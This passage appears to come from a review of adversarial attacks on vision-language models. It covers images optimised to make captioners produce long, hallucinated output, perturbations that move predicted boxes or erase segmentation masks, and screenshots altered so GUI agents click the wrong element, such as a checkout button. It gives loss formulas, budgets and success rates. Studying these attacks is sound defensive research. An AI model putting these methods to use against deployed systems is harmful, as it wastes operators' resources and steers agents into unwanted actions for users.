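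Much of the extra text is false. MiniGPT-4 correctly described the clean version of a photograph of two skiers, but for the verbose version it wrote that one person wore a suit apparently made of snow and the other held a gun. BLIP's long captions are barely coherent, while the models built on Vicuna write fluent sentences, so a user might take longer to distrust their output.

Gao and colleagues measured invented objects with CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the picture. They used an image segmentation model to identify the objects in each picture. On MS-COCO, the share of invented objects rose from 11% to 80% for BLIP, from 12% to 52% for BLIP-2, from 24% to 56% for InstructBLIP and from 19% to 47% for MiniGPT-4.

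They also used Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions that most influence the output. In their examples, the marked region of a clean image is usually the object that the caption names, while for verbose images it spreads over the whole picture.

Gao and colleagues suggest that invented objects and scattered attention lead to the longer text, but it is at least as plausible that the longer text leads to both. A model that cannot stop soon runs out of real things to describe and starts inventing them, and a long description of any picture will draw on more of it than a caption about one object. Gao and colleagues compared long answers with short ones, so they can't separate the two explanations. Long answers to clean images, from a model with its stopping rule switched off, would have been a better baseline.

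### Reusing an image

Making a verbose image takes far more energy than answering one. For BLIP-2, 1,000 PGD steps took 442 seconds and 67,231 joules, and each answer to the resulting image used 322 joules, compared with 18 for a clean one. An attacker would have to send the image about 220 times before the victim's extra energy use exceeded the energy spent on making it. With 100 steps, the answer shrinks to 70 tokens, but the break-even point falls to about 55 uses. Gao and colleagues therefore propose sending many copies of one image at once, as in a flood of network traffic.

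An image computed to slow down one model can also slow down another. On MS-COCO, MiniGPT-4 generated 229 tokens for images computed on BLIP, 271 for InstructBLIP and 297 for BLIP-2, compared with 321 for images computed on MiniGPT-4 itself. BLIP-2 generated about 140 tokens for images from either InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4, which both use Vicuna, but only 36 for images from BLIP. Images computed on the other models raised the length of InstructBLIP's answers from 64 tokens to between 92 and 109.

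These figures suggest that the attack can work without white-box access, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both reuse BLIP-2's image encoder, so an image that misleads one of the three is more likely to mislead the others. MiniGPT-4 also wrote long answers to images from an attack that was not designed to increase length. The results with BLIP as the target are unreliable, because two of the three have response times and energy use that match clean runs of InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. These values were probably entered in the wrong rows.

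### From one image to eight frames

Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples*, applied the method to models that take video. The delayed EOS loss and the uncertainty loss stay the same. A frame feature diversity loss replaces the token diversity loss:

L₃ = −‖[h₁(X′); h₂(X′); … ; h_M(X′)]‖_*

X′ is the altered video, M is the number of frames, and hⱼ is the feature vector the model extracts from frame j. The rows of the matrix now represent input frames, whereas in the image attack they represented answer tokens. Neighbouring frames usually look alike, so a model can sum up a clip in a few words. Raising the nuclear norm makes their features less similar, so that the frames no longer seem to belong to one scene.

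The tests used 500 clips each from the MSVD and TGIF datasets, with eight frames per clip. The budget was again 8, but averaged over the frames, and the output limit stayed at 512 tokens.

| Model | Videos | Tokens, clean | Tokens, NICGSlowDown | Tokens, verbose video | Response time, clean → verbose (s) | Energy, clean → verbose (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat-2 | MSVD | 14 | 30 | 166 | 4.8 → 35.9 | 153 → 1,323 |
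| | TGIF | 14 | 25 | 198 | 5.2 → 46.1 | 163 → 1,742 |
| Video-Vicuna | MSVD | 77 | 231 | 263 | 13.1 → 45.5 | 429 → 1,489 |
| | TGIF | 84 | 235 | 278 | 13.9 → 47.9 | 442 → 1,513 |
| Video-LLaMA | MSVD | 60 | 173 | 180 | 12.0 → 41.2 | 442 → 1,815 |
| | TGIF | 60 | 171 | 179 | 13.0 → 39.8 | 496 → 1,727 |

The overall factors, again computed as ratios of sums, are 4.04 on MSVD and 4.14 on TGIF. VideoChat-2, whose captions for clean videos are short, has factors of 12 and 14, while the other two models have factors between 3.0 and 3.4. VideoChat-2 also accounts for most of the advantage over NICGSlowDown. On Video-LLaMA, the new method produced only 4 to 5% more tokens than NICGSlowDown.

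Optimising the frames jointly did help on VideoChat-2. On MSVD, the joint attack produced 166 tokens, compared with 105 for eight frames optimised separately as verbose images and 71 for a single such frame. The budget had a much stronger effect than on BLIP-2. VideoChat-2's output rose from 42 tokens at a budget of 4 to 450 at 16, and averaged 508 at 32, close to the limit.

Videos optimised on one model also lengthened the answers of the others, though by less than a direct attack. VideoChat-2 wrote 63 to 73 tokens for MSVD clips optimised on the other two models. Gao and colleagues always fed the altered frames to the model directly as files. They did not test whether the effect persists when a camera films a real scene, and they name this as their main limitation.

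### Which loss does the most work

Both papers repeat the attack with every combination of the losses, on BLIP-2 for images and VideoChat-2 for video. These are the average lengths in tokens, where "diversity" means token diversity for images and frame feature diversity for video:

| Losses | BLIP-2, MS-COCO | BLIP-2, ImageNet | VideoChat-2, MSVD | VideoChat-2, TGIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean input) | 9 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
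| EOS | 119 | 148 | 28 | 25 |
| Uncertainty | 140 | 161 | 120 | 133 |
| Diversity | 104 | 129 | 92 | 111 |
| EOS + uncertainty | 178 | 218 | 127 | 165 |
| EOS + diversity | 151 | 152 | 102 | 142 |
| Uncertainty + diversity | 177 | 206 | 133 | 184 |
| All three | 227 | 251 | 166 | 198 |

The uncertainty loss is the strongest on its own in all four columns, and removing it weakens the attack most. On MS-COCO, removing it shortens the answers by 76 tokens, compared with 50 for the EOS loss and 49 for the diversity loss. For images, it is only modestly stronger than the other two, and any one of the three losses produces answers more than ten times the clean length. For video, the difference is large, since lowering the probability of EOS by itself only doubles the length. On VideoChat-2, changing what the model writes seems to lengthen answers more than making it less likely to stop.

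For videos, frame features are also a better target than hidden states. When the token diversity loss replaced the frame feature loss, the full attack raised output length to 134 tokens on MSVD, hardly more than the 127 it reached with no diversity loss.

How the attack combines the losses matters as much as which ones it includes. With all three losses but no decaying weights or momentum, BLIP-2 wrote 152 tokens on MS-COCO and 145 on ImageNet, the latter slightly fewer than with the EOS loss alone. Adding decay without momentum raised the lengths to 200 and 231, and using both raised them to 227 and 251. Gao and colleagues chose the settings by a grid search on BLIP-2, and the best result of that search is identical to BLIP-2's entry in their main results. They seem to have tuned the weights on the evaluation images, which would inflate the method's results on that model.

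For video, the printed settings are hard to reconcile with the ablation. They divide the EOS term by more than 100,000 and the diversity term by about 500, which should leave the EOS term with almost no influence. Yet adding the EOS loss to the other two losses raised the answer length on MSVD from 133 to 166 tokens.

The ranking of the losses comes from two models with very short clean captions, and a newer model gave different results. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Fu and colleagues obtained 844 tokens using only the EOS loss, which they criticise as inefficient because it applies equal pressure at every position. Complete verbose images, which add the uncertainty and diversity losses, produced 328 tokens with the same budget, number of steps and output limit of 1,024. The added losses may have worked against the EOS loss on that model, or the weights tuned on BLIP-2 may have suited it badly.

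## Images that move the predicted box (2024)

The methods used to make verbose images can also change the four coordinates of a predicted box. Gao and colleagues tried this in their short workshop paper on visual grounding from May 2024. They attacked one model, the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-v2, which writes coordinates as ordinary text.

### Four objectives

All four attacks use PGD to turn the original image x into an altered image x̂ within the budget ε. They differ in the quantity that PGD raises or lowers.

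The image embedding attack ignores the text. It uses only the vision encoder f, and moves the embeddings of the altered image as far as possible from those of the original:

max ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₂²

The formula doesn't include a box, so the attack relies on the language model making errors when it receives embeddings that no longer represent the picture. At x̂ = x the distance is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and PGD has to start from a slightly altered copy. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) uses the same objective on newer models and starts from an image with very faint random noise.

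The textual bounding box attack works on the model's output. Write tᵢ for a referring expression, bᵢ for the correct box, bᵢ(j) for the j-th token of that box written as text, and bᵢ(<j) for the tokens before it. The attack makes the correct text as unlikely as possible:

min Σⱼ log p( bᵢ(j) | bᵢ(<j), x̂, tᵢ )

Both of these attacks are untargeted. The other two maximise the same kind of sum for a box that the attacker has chosen. In the exclusive attack, every object gets the same target box b_u:

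max Σⱼ log p( b_u(j) | b_u(<j), x̂, tᵢ )

Gao and colleagues chose a target box in the top left corner of the picture, covering 4% of its area. If the box has the picture's proportions, its coordinates are (0, 0, 20, 20) on a scale from 0 to 100. The attack succeeds when the predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with the target, so the two need not match exactly. For example, a prediction of (0, 0, 28, 28) has an IoU of 400/784 = 0.51, and (0, 0, 15, 15) has an IoU of 225/400 = 0.56.

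The permuted attack gives each object the box of the next one:

max Σⱼ log p( b₍ᵢ₊₁₎ mod N(j) | b₍ᵢ₊₁₎ mod N(<j), x̂, tᵢ )

Here N is the number of objects, and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Suppose a picture shows a man (object 0), a dog (object 1) and a bicycle (object 2). For "the man", the target is the dog's box, because 1 mod 3 is 1. For "the dog", it is the bicycle's box, because 2 mod 3 is 2. For "the bicycle", it is the man's box, because 3 mod 3 is 0.

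The formula fails when objects are numbered from 1, as they are in the paper, because the second of three objects would get box 0, which does not exist. Numbering from 0 fixes this, but the formula still gives the object in a single-object picture its own box. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025), which also uses other objects as targets, handles this case by sending the box to the top left corner.

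### Results on MiniGPT-v2

The test images came from RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. RefCOCO+ leaves out expressions that give an absolute position, such as "on the right". RefCOCOg has longer descriptions, with an average of 8.4 words per expression compared with 3.6 in the other two, according to *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Gao and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps with a budget of 16, twice what they used for most verbose images.

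The first three numeric columns give the share of predictions that match the correct box (IoU@0.5, in %), so lower values mean a stronger attack. The last two give the share that match the attacker's box, before and after the attack.

| Test set | No attack | Embedding attack | Textual attack | Exclusive target | Permuted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO val | 84.96 | 29.58 | 43.60 | 0.14 → 62.12 | 5.69 → 27.87 |
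| RefCOCO test-A | 89.39 | 35.60 | 49.60 | 0.08 → 63.94 | 5.17 → 30.26 |
| RefCOCO test-B | 82.15 | 19.23 | 36.58 | 0.22 → 60.98 | 7.43 → 29.37 |
| RefCOCO+ val | 76.22 | 21.86 | 36.18 | 0.11 → 61.93 | 10.65 → 29.91 |
| RefCOCO+ test-A | 82.57 | 27.78 | 42.42 | 0.05 → 62.90 | 7.87 → 30.66 |
| RefCOCO+ test-B | 70.30 | 12.64 | 28.65 | 0.21 → 61.11 | 14.10 → 33.22 |
| RefCOCOg val | 81.61 | 19.28 | 36.74 | 0.20 → 60.96 | 10.09 → 30.12 |
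| RefCOCOg test | 82.01 | 19.91 | 37.41 | 0.04 → 60.77 | 10.15 → 29.69 |
| Mean | 81.15 | 23.24 | 38.90 | 0.13 → 61.84 | 8.89 → 30.14 |

The paper's text gives a mean of 33.90% for the textual attack, but the eight values in its table average 38.90%. The other five means in the text agree with the tables, so 33.90% is probably a typo, which makes the textual attack look five points stronger than it was. The actual gap between the two untargeted attacks is about 16 points, and the embedding attack was stronger on all eight test sets.

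The figures for the untargeted attacks don't measure how far the boxes moved. Gao and colleagues also did not test random noise of the same size, which would have separated the effect of the optimisation from that of added noise.

The results of the exclusive attack show more about where the boxes went. Before the attack, the model almost never puts a box in the corner, but afterwards it does so for 60.8% to 63.9% of expressions, depending on the test set. This rate hardly varies between test sets, although the model's clean accuracy varies by 19 points.

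For the permuted attack, the starting value is 8.89%, measured before the pictures were altered. Some of this probably comes from ordinary mistakes in which the model picks another object in the same picture, since the value is lowest on RefCOCO test-A, where the clean model makes the fewest errors, and highest on RefCOCO+ test-B, where it makes the most. Pictures with only one object could also add to it, if the test included any. The attack itself accounts for about 21 of the 30 points.

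Gao and colleagues suggest that the permuted attack is harder because its target boxes are smaller than the corner box and vary from object to object. The explanation based on size is doubtful. In a photograph of 640 × 480 pixels, a common size in MS-COCO, the corner box covers 4% of the area, the same as a square with sides of 111 pixels. Dong and colleagues report that the objects in the RefCOCO test data are the size of squares with sides between 105 and 607 pixels, so almost all the permuted targets are larger than the corner box. It seems more important that the corner box is fixed. Two of its four coordinates are always zero, and the attack does not require the model to connect an expression with any particular part of the picture.

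### Why disturbing the encoder did more harm

Gao and colleagues think the embedding attack is strong because it disrupts the image features that grounding depends on. They suggest that the textual attack mainly affects text generation, which may matter less in a task that relies so heavily on the image.

This cannot be the whole reason. Both attacks change only pixels, which affect the language model only through the encoder, so the textual attack must also work by changing the encoder's embeddings. The two attacks change these embeddings in different directions because their objectives differ.

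Regardless of the encoder, the textual objective lowers the probability of only one exact string, and a slightly different string can describe nearly the same box. If the correct box is (20, 30, 60, 70) and the model outputs (21, 31, 61, 71), all four numbers are wrong but the IoU is still 0.91. The sum of log-probabilities also has no lower limit, so PGD can keep improving the objective by making a single token ever less likely, even if that token is a final digit or a bracket.

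The exclusive attack supports this reading. It uses the same kind of sum, the same number of steps and the same path through the model. It moved 61.84% of the boxes to the corner, so at most about 38% of the predictions could have been correct, slightly below the 38.90% that remained correct under the untargeted version. On average, pushing the model toward a specific wrong answer reduced accuracy at least as much as making the right answer unlikely.

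In later experiments on screenshots, Ran and Zhao again found that an embedding attack worked better than an attack on the probability of the correct coordinate text. However, an output objective that accounts for the coordinates' numerical values worked better than both.

The embedding attack probably damages much more than grounding. Dong and colleagues replaced the referring expressions with "the one", leaving the models no description to go by, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B still found the correct object in 35% of cases in RefCOCO, 39% in RefCOCO+ and 38% in RefCOCOg. MiniGPT-v2 under the embedding attack averaged 28%, 21% and 20% on the same three datasets. The comparison is rough because the models are very different, but it suggests that the attacked model did worse than one that sees the picture properly and guesses which object the user means.

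Zini and colleagues measured the attack's wider effect by asking four newer VLMs for one-sentence descriptions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Another language model judged whether the meaning had changed. At a budget of about 13, the untargeted encoder attack changed the meaning in 93% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the model. Encoder attacks were much less reliable at controlling what the model said. When the researchers moved the embeddings towards those of a second, randomly chosen picture, the model described that picture in only 2% to 41% of cases.

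Attacking only the encoder also takes less compute, because the encoders of those four models hold between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters and the attacker never has to run the language model while computing the image. *VEAttack* (2025) applied an encoder attack to ReCLIP, a grounding method built on the image–text model CLIP. With a budget of only 2, the attack reduced accuracy on the RefCOCO validation set from 48.2% to 27.1%. This result is weak evidence of how a current VLM would do at that budget, because ReCLIP has low accuracy even without an attack and depends directly on CLIP's encoder.

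Gao and colleagues tested only MiniGPT-v2, a model from 2023, with a single budget and full access to its weights. They did not check whether images computed on MiniGPT-v2 also mislead other models, so the figures don't apply to a service whose weights are secret. The embedding attack needs only the encoder's weights, so it is the more plausible threat to a closed product that uses a public encoder. The paper includes no defence, not even saving the image as a JPEG. Research on defending grounding came later.

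### One image for many expressions

A targeted image is more dangerous if it works for any expression, not only the one the attacker had in mind, because an attacker who posts an altered photograph online does not know what other people will ask about it.

The embedding attack has no text in its formula, so a single altered image serves every expression. The other three formulas each contain one expression tᵢ and no sum over expressions. Taken literally, they produce a new perturbation for each expression. Gao and colleagues describe the aims more broadly. The exclusive attack is supposed to work "regardless of the input textual prompt", and the permuted attack to rearrange all the boxes within a picture. An image that did this would have to satisfy all the expressions at once, for example by maximising

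Σᵢ Σⱼ log p( b_u(j) | b_u(<j), x̂, tᵢ )

for the exclusive attack. The paper has no such formula and reports no test with expressions left out of the optimisation. The safer interpretation of the 61.84% is that the attacker knew the expression in advance. If so, the permuted attack did not exchange several boxes in one image. It made one object at a time take its neighbour's box.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *MBA*, looked for a single perturbation that works across expressions. They attacked referring segmentation models, which take the same kind of expression but mark the object's pixels with a mask instead of drawing a box. The mask comes from a dedicated output network, so these models do not write coordinates as text. The aim was an empty mask, as if the object were not there. For K expressions t₁ … t_K, the basic attack looks for one perturbation δ:

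min_δ Σₖ L( f(x + δ, tₖ), M )

where f is now the whole segmentation model, M is the empty mask and L measures how far the model's mask is from it. With K = 1 the image fits one expression. With more, it has to work for all of them, but Chen and colleagues found that it could still fail on expressions outside the set. They therefore added an opponent:

min_δ max_P Σₖ L( f(x + δ, Eₖ + Pₖ), M )

Eₖ is the embedding of expression k, and Pₖ is a small change to it. The inner step adjusts the text embeddings so that the model finds the object again, and the outer step adjusts the image to hide it again. The embeddings change once for every ten image updates. These changes are used only to optimize the image, and the finished attack does not alter the user's words.

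The tests used 750 pictures from each of the three RefCOCO sets and an image budget of 16. For every object, one randomly chosen expression went into the optimisation, and the remaining expressions, about four times as many, served as the test. An attempt succeeded if the model's mask had fewer than 30% as many pixels as the correct one. A full-sized mask on the wrong object therefore counted as a failure. These are the success rates on RefCOCO:

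| Model | One expression | Several expressions | Several, with altered text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVF-SAM | 36.6% | 81.7% | 84.1% |
| EVF-SAM2 | 16.0% | 26.4% | 34.6% |
| DMMI | 43.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% |

Most of the improvement on EVF-SAM and DMMI came from using several expressions. The altered text embeddings added two points on EVF-SAM and five on DMMI. They contributed nearly half of the gain on EVF-SAM2, but two thirds of the attempts on that model still failed. Chen and colleagues attribute its resistance to its memory mechanism, which reinforces predictions with earlier ones. This explanation is hard to accept for a single photograph, because there are no earlier predictions.

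The unseen expressions were only new descriptions of objects that the attack had already covered, because the optimisation included one expression for every object. The single-expression version covered only one object per picture, so part of its disadvantage may have come from missing the other objects rather than from sensitivity to wording. The attack also needed a fairly large budget. In runs apparently made with DMMI on RefCOCOg, success fell from 63% at a budget of 16 to 31% at 8 and 11% at 4.

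An empty mask is the same wrong answer for every expression, so this experiment is closest to the exclusive attack. It suggests that a single image could send every box to one corner, at least when the attacker can guess which objects people will ask about. A true permutation would be harder, because the model would still have to tell the expressions apart and produce a different wrong box for each one.

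Chen and colleagues also suggest that people could protect their photographs by altering them in this way before posting, so that segmentation models could not cut out the people or objects in them.

### A benchmark called adversarial

Ref-Adv, a benchmark from February 2026, uses unperturbed images with hard distractors, which are objects of the same category as the correct one that fit part of the description. If the expression asks for the parked car that is not silver, a silver car parked beside it is a hard distractor. Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, call Ref-Adv an "adversarial benchmark", but "adversarial" refers to these distractors, so low scores on it are not further evidence of attacks that perturb images.

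Dong and colleagues built the benchmark from ordinary photographs with at least three objects of the same category. GPT-4o wrote most of the expressions by picking out the two most similar objects, listing what distinguished them, and including just enough detail to identify one. An expression stayed in the set only if three human checkers all found it correct and unambiguous, and fewer than one in five of GPT-4o's expressions passed. The benchmark has 5,000 target objects in 2,833 pictures. The expressions average 11.5 words, and about 21% contain a negation, compared with 1% in RefCOCO.

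Ref-Adv is harder than RefCOCO because its distractors match the expression more closely and the model has to understand more of the expression. The number of distractors is nearly the same. By Dong and colleagues' count, a Ref-Adv picture has on average 4.01 objects of the target's category besides the target, and a RefCOCO picture has 3.99. Qwen2.5-VL-72B located 92.7% of the objects in RefCOCO and 58.3% in Ref-Adv. On a public subset of 1,142 Ref-Adv cases, Sato and colleagues list 68.0% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, the best single model in their main comparison.

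The errors on Ref-Adv occur without an attacker, so they are ordinary mistakes, like the 19% of expressions that MiniGPT-v2 got wrong on unaltered images. A model could improve on Ref-Adv by handling negations better and still be just as vulnerable to images altered by an attacker.

The same caution applies to methods that raise the score. Sato and colleagues take boxes from three models and keep the region where most of them agree, which brought accuracy on the subset to 69.8%. This works because models from different families are often misled by different distractors. The vote would help against a computed perturbation only if the altered image misled at most one of the three models, and they did not test that.

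## Screenshots that misdirect a click (2025–2026)

A GUI agent, which operates a computer by reading screenshots, acts on its predictions immediately, whereas a person can ignore a box that a VLM draws around the wrong object in a photograph. Ran and Zhao show a web shop where a slightly altered screenshot moves the click from the quantity field to the checkout button. A shifted click can also submit a form or open another page on the user's behalf.

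Such errors accumulate over a task because, as Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUI-Perturbed*, every later action depends on finding the right element first. If an agent finds the right element 91% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through ten clicks without a mistake in 39% of tasks (0.91¹⁰). An agent may notice a wrong click and go back, but it can't easily undo a payment.

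### A first test on three models

*On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested three GUI grounding models of roughly 7 billion parameters, SeeClick, OS-Atlas and UGround, on ScreenSpot-v2. This benchmark has 1,272 tasks on phone, desktop and web screenshots, and each task describes one piece of text or one icon.

The researchers first tested natural noise (random pixel noise, blur, colour shifts and contrast changes), which is not designed to fool the model. OS-Atlas and UGround lost little accuracy, and the largest drop was 5.27%, for OS-Atlas on blurred screenshots. Accuracy fell much further at low resolution. When the researchers limited screenshots to 200,704 pixels in total, as many as in a 448 × 448 square, OS-Atlas fell from 82.33% to 44.85% and UGround from 86.81% to 70.20%.

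The untargeted attack applied the 2024 embedding attack to screenshots. The targeted attack raised the probability that the model would output the text for a location in the top left corner. Both used PGD with 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 16. The target region covered 0.04% of the screen, a hundredth of the share that the corner box covered in the 2024 experiments on photographs. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, the region is about 38 × 22 pixels, smaller than most icons.

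In the table, the untargeted ASR is the share of the model's clean accuracy that the attack removed, averaged over six task categories. The targeted ASR is the share of clicks that landed in the corner region. The remaining accuracy was calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Resolution | Clean accuracy | Untargeted ASR | Remaining accuracy | Targeted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | high | 82.33% | 59.00% | about 35% | 0.43% |
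| UGround | high | 86.81% | 41.32% | about 52% | 9.85% |
| SeeClick | low | 52.07% | 72.73% | about 13% | 76.33% |
| OS-Atlas | low | 44.85% | 63.37% | about 18% | 3.66% |
| UGround | low | 70.20% | 70.90% | about 21% | 23.30% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed much more often at low resolution. For untargeted attacks, this is true of UGround, but the success rate against OS-Atlas was only four points higher at low resolution. Resolution also can't explain why SeeClick was so easy to steer, since targeted attacks succeeded far less often against the other two models at the same resolution. SeeClick builds on Qwen-VL, an older model than the Qwen2-VL behind the other two, which may account for some of the difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that OS-Atlas was hardest to steer because it outputs a box, so the attack has to control four numbers instead of two.

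At high resolution, then, the attacker could often spoil a click but could rarely choose where it went.

### Objectives that follow the click

In August 2026 Ran and Zhao attacked OS-Atlas and UGround again, with a method they call MissClick. An objective that treats coordinates as ordinary text gains as much from changing the last digit as from changing the first. MissClick's objectives take account of each digit's place value. A coordinate c with m digits d₁ … d_m has the value

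c = Σⱼ aⱼ dⱼ, with aⱼ = 10^(m−j),

where aⱼ is the place value of the j-th digit.

Like the earlier attacks, MissClick feeds the model a prepared answer while it computes the perturbation. At each digit position, it takes the model's scores for the tokens 0 to 9, ignores the rest of the vocabulary, and converts the ten scores into probabilities pⱼ(v). It then replaces each digit by its expected value and adds up the results to obtain a soft coordinate:

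d̃ⱼ = Σᵥ v · pⱼ(v)

c̃ = Σⱼ aⱼ d̃ⱼ

Suppose the correct hundreds digit is 9. Moving one percentage point of probability from 9 to 8 shifts the soft coordinate by 1, while moving it to 2 shifts the coordinate by 7. The gradient therefore pushes probability toward digits that send the click far away.

The untargeted version, MissClick-U, maximises the squared distance between the soft click and the centre u of the correct element:

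L_U = ‖r(c̃) − u‖²

Here c̃ stands for all the soft coordinates together, and r converts them into a click.

A targeted attack could minimise the same distance to a point of the attacker's choice, but the soft coordinate can reach that point while the real click lands somewhere else. In Ran and Zhao's example, the target's hundreds digit is 5, and the model gives a probability of 0.48 to the digit 1, 0.16 to 8 and 0.36 to 9. The expected digit is

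1 × 0.48 + 8 × 0.16 + 9 × 0.36 = 0.48 + 1.28 + 3.24 = 5.

The objective is already satisfied at this position, but greedy decoding picks 1, the most probable digit, and 5 has no probability. If the other digits are right, the click lands 400 units from the target, which is 40% of the screen's width for a horizontal coordinate. This matters less for an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the click lands at almost any other location.

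The targeted version, MissClick-T, therefore raises the probability of the target digits themselves and weights each one by its place value:

L_T = − Σₖ Σⱼ aₖⱼ log pₖⱼ(d*ₖⱼ) / Σₖ Σⱼ aₖⱼ

The index k runs over the coordinates, and d*ₖⱼ is the target digit at position j of coordinate k. For the point (950, 730), the hundreds digits together get 200/222 = 90% of the weight, the tens digits 9% and the ones digits 1%. The attack loses some accuracy in the last digit, but this rarely matters because most buttons are more than a few units wide.

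L_T includes only the digits, not the commas and brackets between them. If the target coordinate is 45 and the model writes 450, the click lands far from the target, but the extra digit does not change the loss.

### How well MissClick controls the click

Ran and Zhao also used ScreenSpot-v2 and counted only tasks that the model had solved on the unaltered screenshot, which left 1,071 untargeted tasks for OS-Atlas and 1,123 for UGround. For the targeted attack, they randomly chose another labelled element from the same screenshot. Such an element existed in 769 tasks for OS-Atlas and 801 for UGround. The attacks ran for 100 steps with a budget of 16, as in the 2025 study. An untargeted attack succeeds if the click lands outside the correct element, and a targeted one succeeds if it lands inside the chosen element.

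| Quantity the attack optimises | OS-Atlas, untargeted | UGround, untargeted | OS-Atlas, targeted | UGround, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 58.45% | 42.21% | – | – |
| Probability of the whole answer | 37.91% | 27.07% | 13.13% | 15.61% |
| Probability of the digits, equal weights | 43.88% | 26.98% | 35.24% | 50.69% |
| Probability of the digits, place-value weights | 62.65% | 53.87% | **44.86%** | **62.67%** |
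| Distance of the soft click | **75.07%** | **72.93%** | 15.73% | 27.59% |

The figures in bold are from MissClick. Every answer in its tests contained readable coordinates, so every successful attack caused a real click in the wrong place. Its results for the embedding attack are within a point of Zhao and colleagues' results at high resolution, which makes both studies more credible.

For the targeted attack, most of the improvement came from limiting the objective to the digits. The place-value weights added another 10 points on OS-Atlas and 12 on UGround. The whole-answer objective also covers punctuation and, for OS-Atlas, a repetition of the instruction. These tokens don't affect where the click lands, so optimizing for them is probably wasted computation.

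OS-Atlas was harder to steer than UGround, even though the attack did very well on the objective it optimized. When Ran and Zhao supplied the preceding part of the target answer, OS-Atlas gave the highest probability to the target's hundreds digit in 96% of cases. When it generated the whole answer itself, it wrote that digit in only 58%. The corresponding rates for UGround were 90% and 77%. OS-Atlas writes a longer answer, so an early mistake has more chances to cause errors in later digits.

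Targeted attacks also succeeded less often when they had to move the click farther. In the quarter of tasks with the most distant targets, their success rate fell to 32% on OS-Atlas and 52% on UGround.

MissClick-U succeeded least often on phone screenshots, at about 64% on both models, compared with 78 to 85% on desktop screenshots. Zhao and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern and suggested that phones' simpler interfaces were the reason. Larger targets could also explain it, because a click has to move further to leave a larger button. The median area of Ran and Zhao's target elements was 1.4% of the screen on phones and 0.7% on desktops.

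The attack remained effective when Ran and Zhao allowed much smaller pixel changes, in a test on 300 tasks for each type of attack:

| Budget | OS-Atlas, untargeted | UGround, untargeted | OS-Atlas, targeted | UGround, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.62% | 54.34% | 24.91% | 34.67% |
| 8 | 69.88% | 64.53% | 40.15% | 55.84% |
| 16 | 75.90% | 74.72% | 46.47% | 66.06% |

On the same targeted tasks, the whole-answer objective reached only 13.75% and 17.15% with a pixel-change budget of 16, while MissClick-T did better with a quarter of that budget. MissClick-U misdirected 42% of UGround's clicks after 10 steps, as many as the embedding attack did after 100.

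The attack transferred poorly to a model whose weights it had not used. Images computed on OS-Atlas misdirected 17.01% of UGround's clicks, and images computed on UGround misdirected 38.56% of OS-Atlas's. Targeted success fell to 3.37% and 8.71%, respectively. The embedding attack transferred better only from UGround to OS-Atlas, where it misdirected 54.72% of clicks, almost as many as with images computed on OS-Atlas itself. Since both models build on Qwen2-VL, transfer to an unrelated model may well be weaker.

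Several other conditions favour the attacker in these tests. The attacker can change the whole screenshot, knows the user's instruction, and computes a new perturbation for each combination of screenshot and instruction. Someone who controls only an advertisement or a picture on a web page can alter far fewer pixels. The perturbation must also reach the model intact. Ran and Zhao found that ordinary JPEG compression or blurring removed most of its effect when the attack was not designed to withstand them.

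### Why the targeted rates are not comparable

The targeted rate for UGround was 9.85% in 2025 and 62.67% in 2026, but only part of this increase comes from a better attack. Zhao and colleagues always aimed at the same 0.04% of the screen. Ran and Zhao aimed at real interface elements with a median area of 0.798% of the screen, about 20 times as large, and left out tasks that the model had failed without an attack.

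Both studies used the whole-answer objective, so comparing its success rates gives an idea of how much the test matters. On OS-Atlas it succeeded in 0.43% of cases in the first study and 13.13% in the second, about 30 times as often. On UGround the rates were 9.85% and 15.61%. MissClick's contribution is better measured within the second study, where it raised the success rate from 13.13% to 44.86% on OS-Atlas and from 15.61% to 62.67% on UGround.

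The target's area may matter less than it seems. MissClick-T hit 46.8% of the smallest quarter of targets on OS-Atlas and 59.6% on UGround, close to its overall rates, although even these targets could be almost nine times as large as the corner region. A second difference is that Ran and Zhao's targets contain something to click on. Grounding models learn to place clicks on buttons, icons and text, and the extreme corner of a screen is often empty and far from most elements. Ran and Zhao did not test MissClick on the corner region, so its success rate there is unknown.

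### Adding harmless-looking elements

An attacker can also add something visible to the screen, without using gradients or knowing the model's weights. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* with ordinary icons and other interface elements from existing apps and websites. These elements contain no hidden instructions, so a filter for malicious text has nothing to detect.

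The system uses one VLM to suggest what to add to a screenshot and where. A second component finds a matching element in a large collection and pastes it in. The system gives the model under attack the instruction and uses its click to improve the next suggestions. It rejects elements that substantially cover the correct one or look too much like it, since either would make the test trivial. The search runs for up to five rounds, with three suggestions per round and at most three new elements per suggestion.

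The test set was 885 screenshots that UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-7B, two models specialised in GUI tasks, had both handled correctly. The researchers ran the search once against each of these two models, then tried the results on all five models. An attack counted as successful if any attempt in the five rounds made the model's click miss the correct element.

| Model under attack | Random elements | Search against UI-TARS | Search against GUI-Owl |
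|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | about 82% | 86.87% | 88.89% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | about 23% | 51.65% | 50.96% |
| OpenCUA-7B | about 23% | 51.58% | 51.83% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | about 8% | 32.99% | 34.43% |
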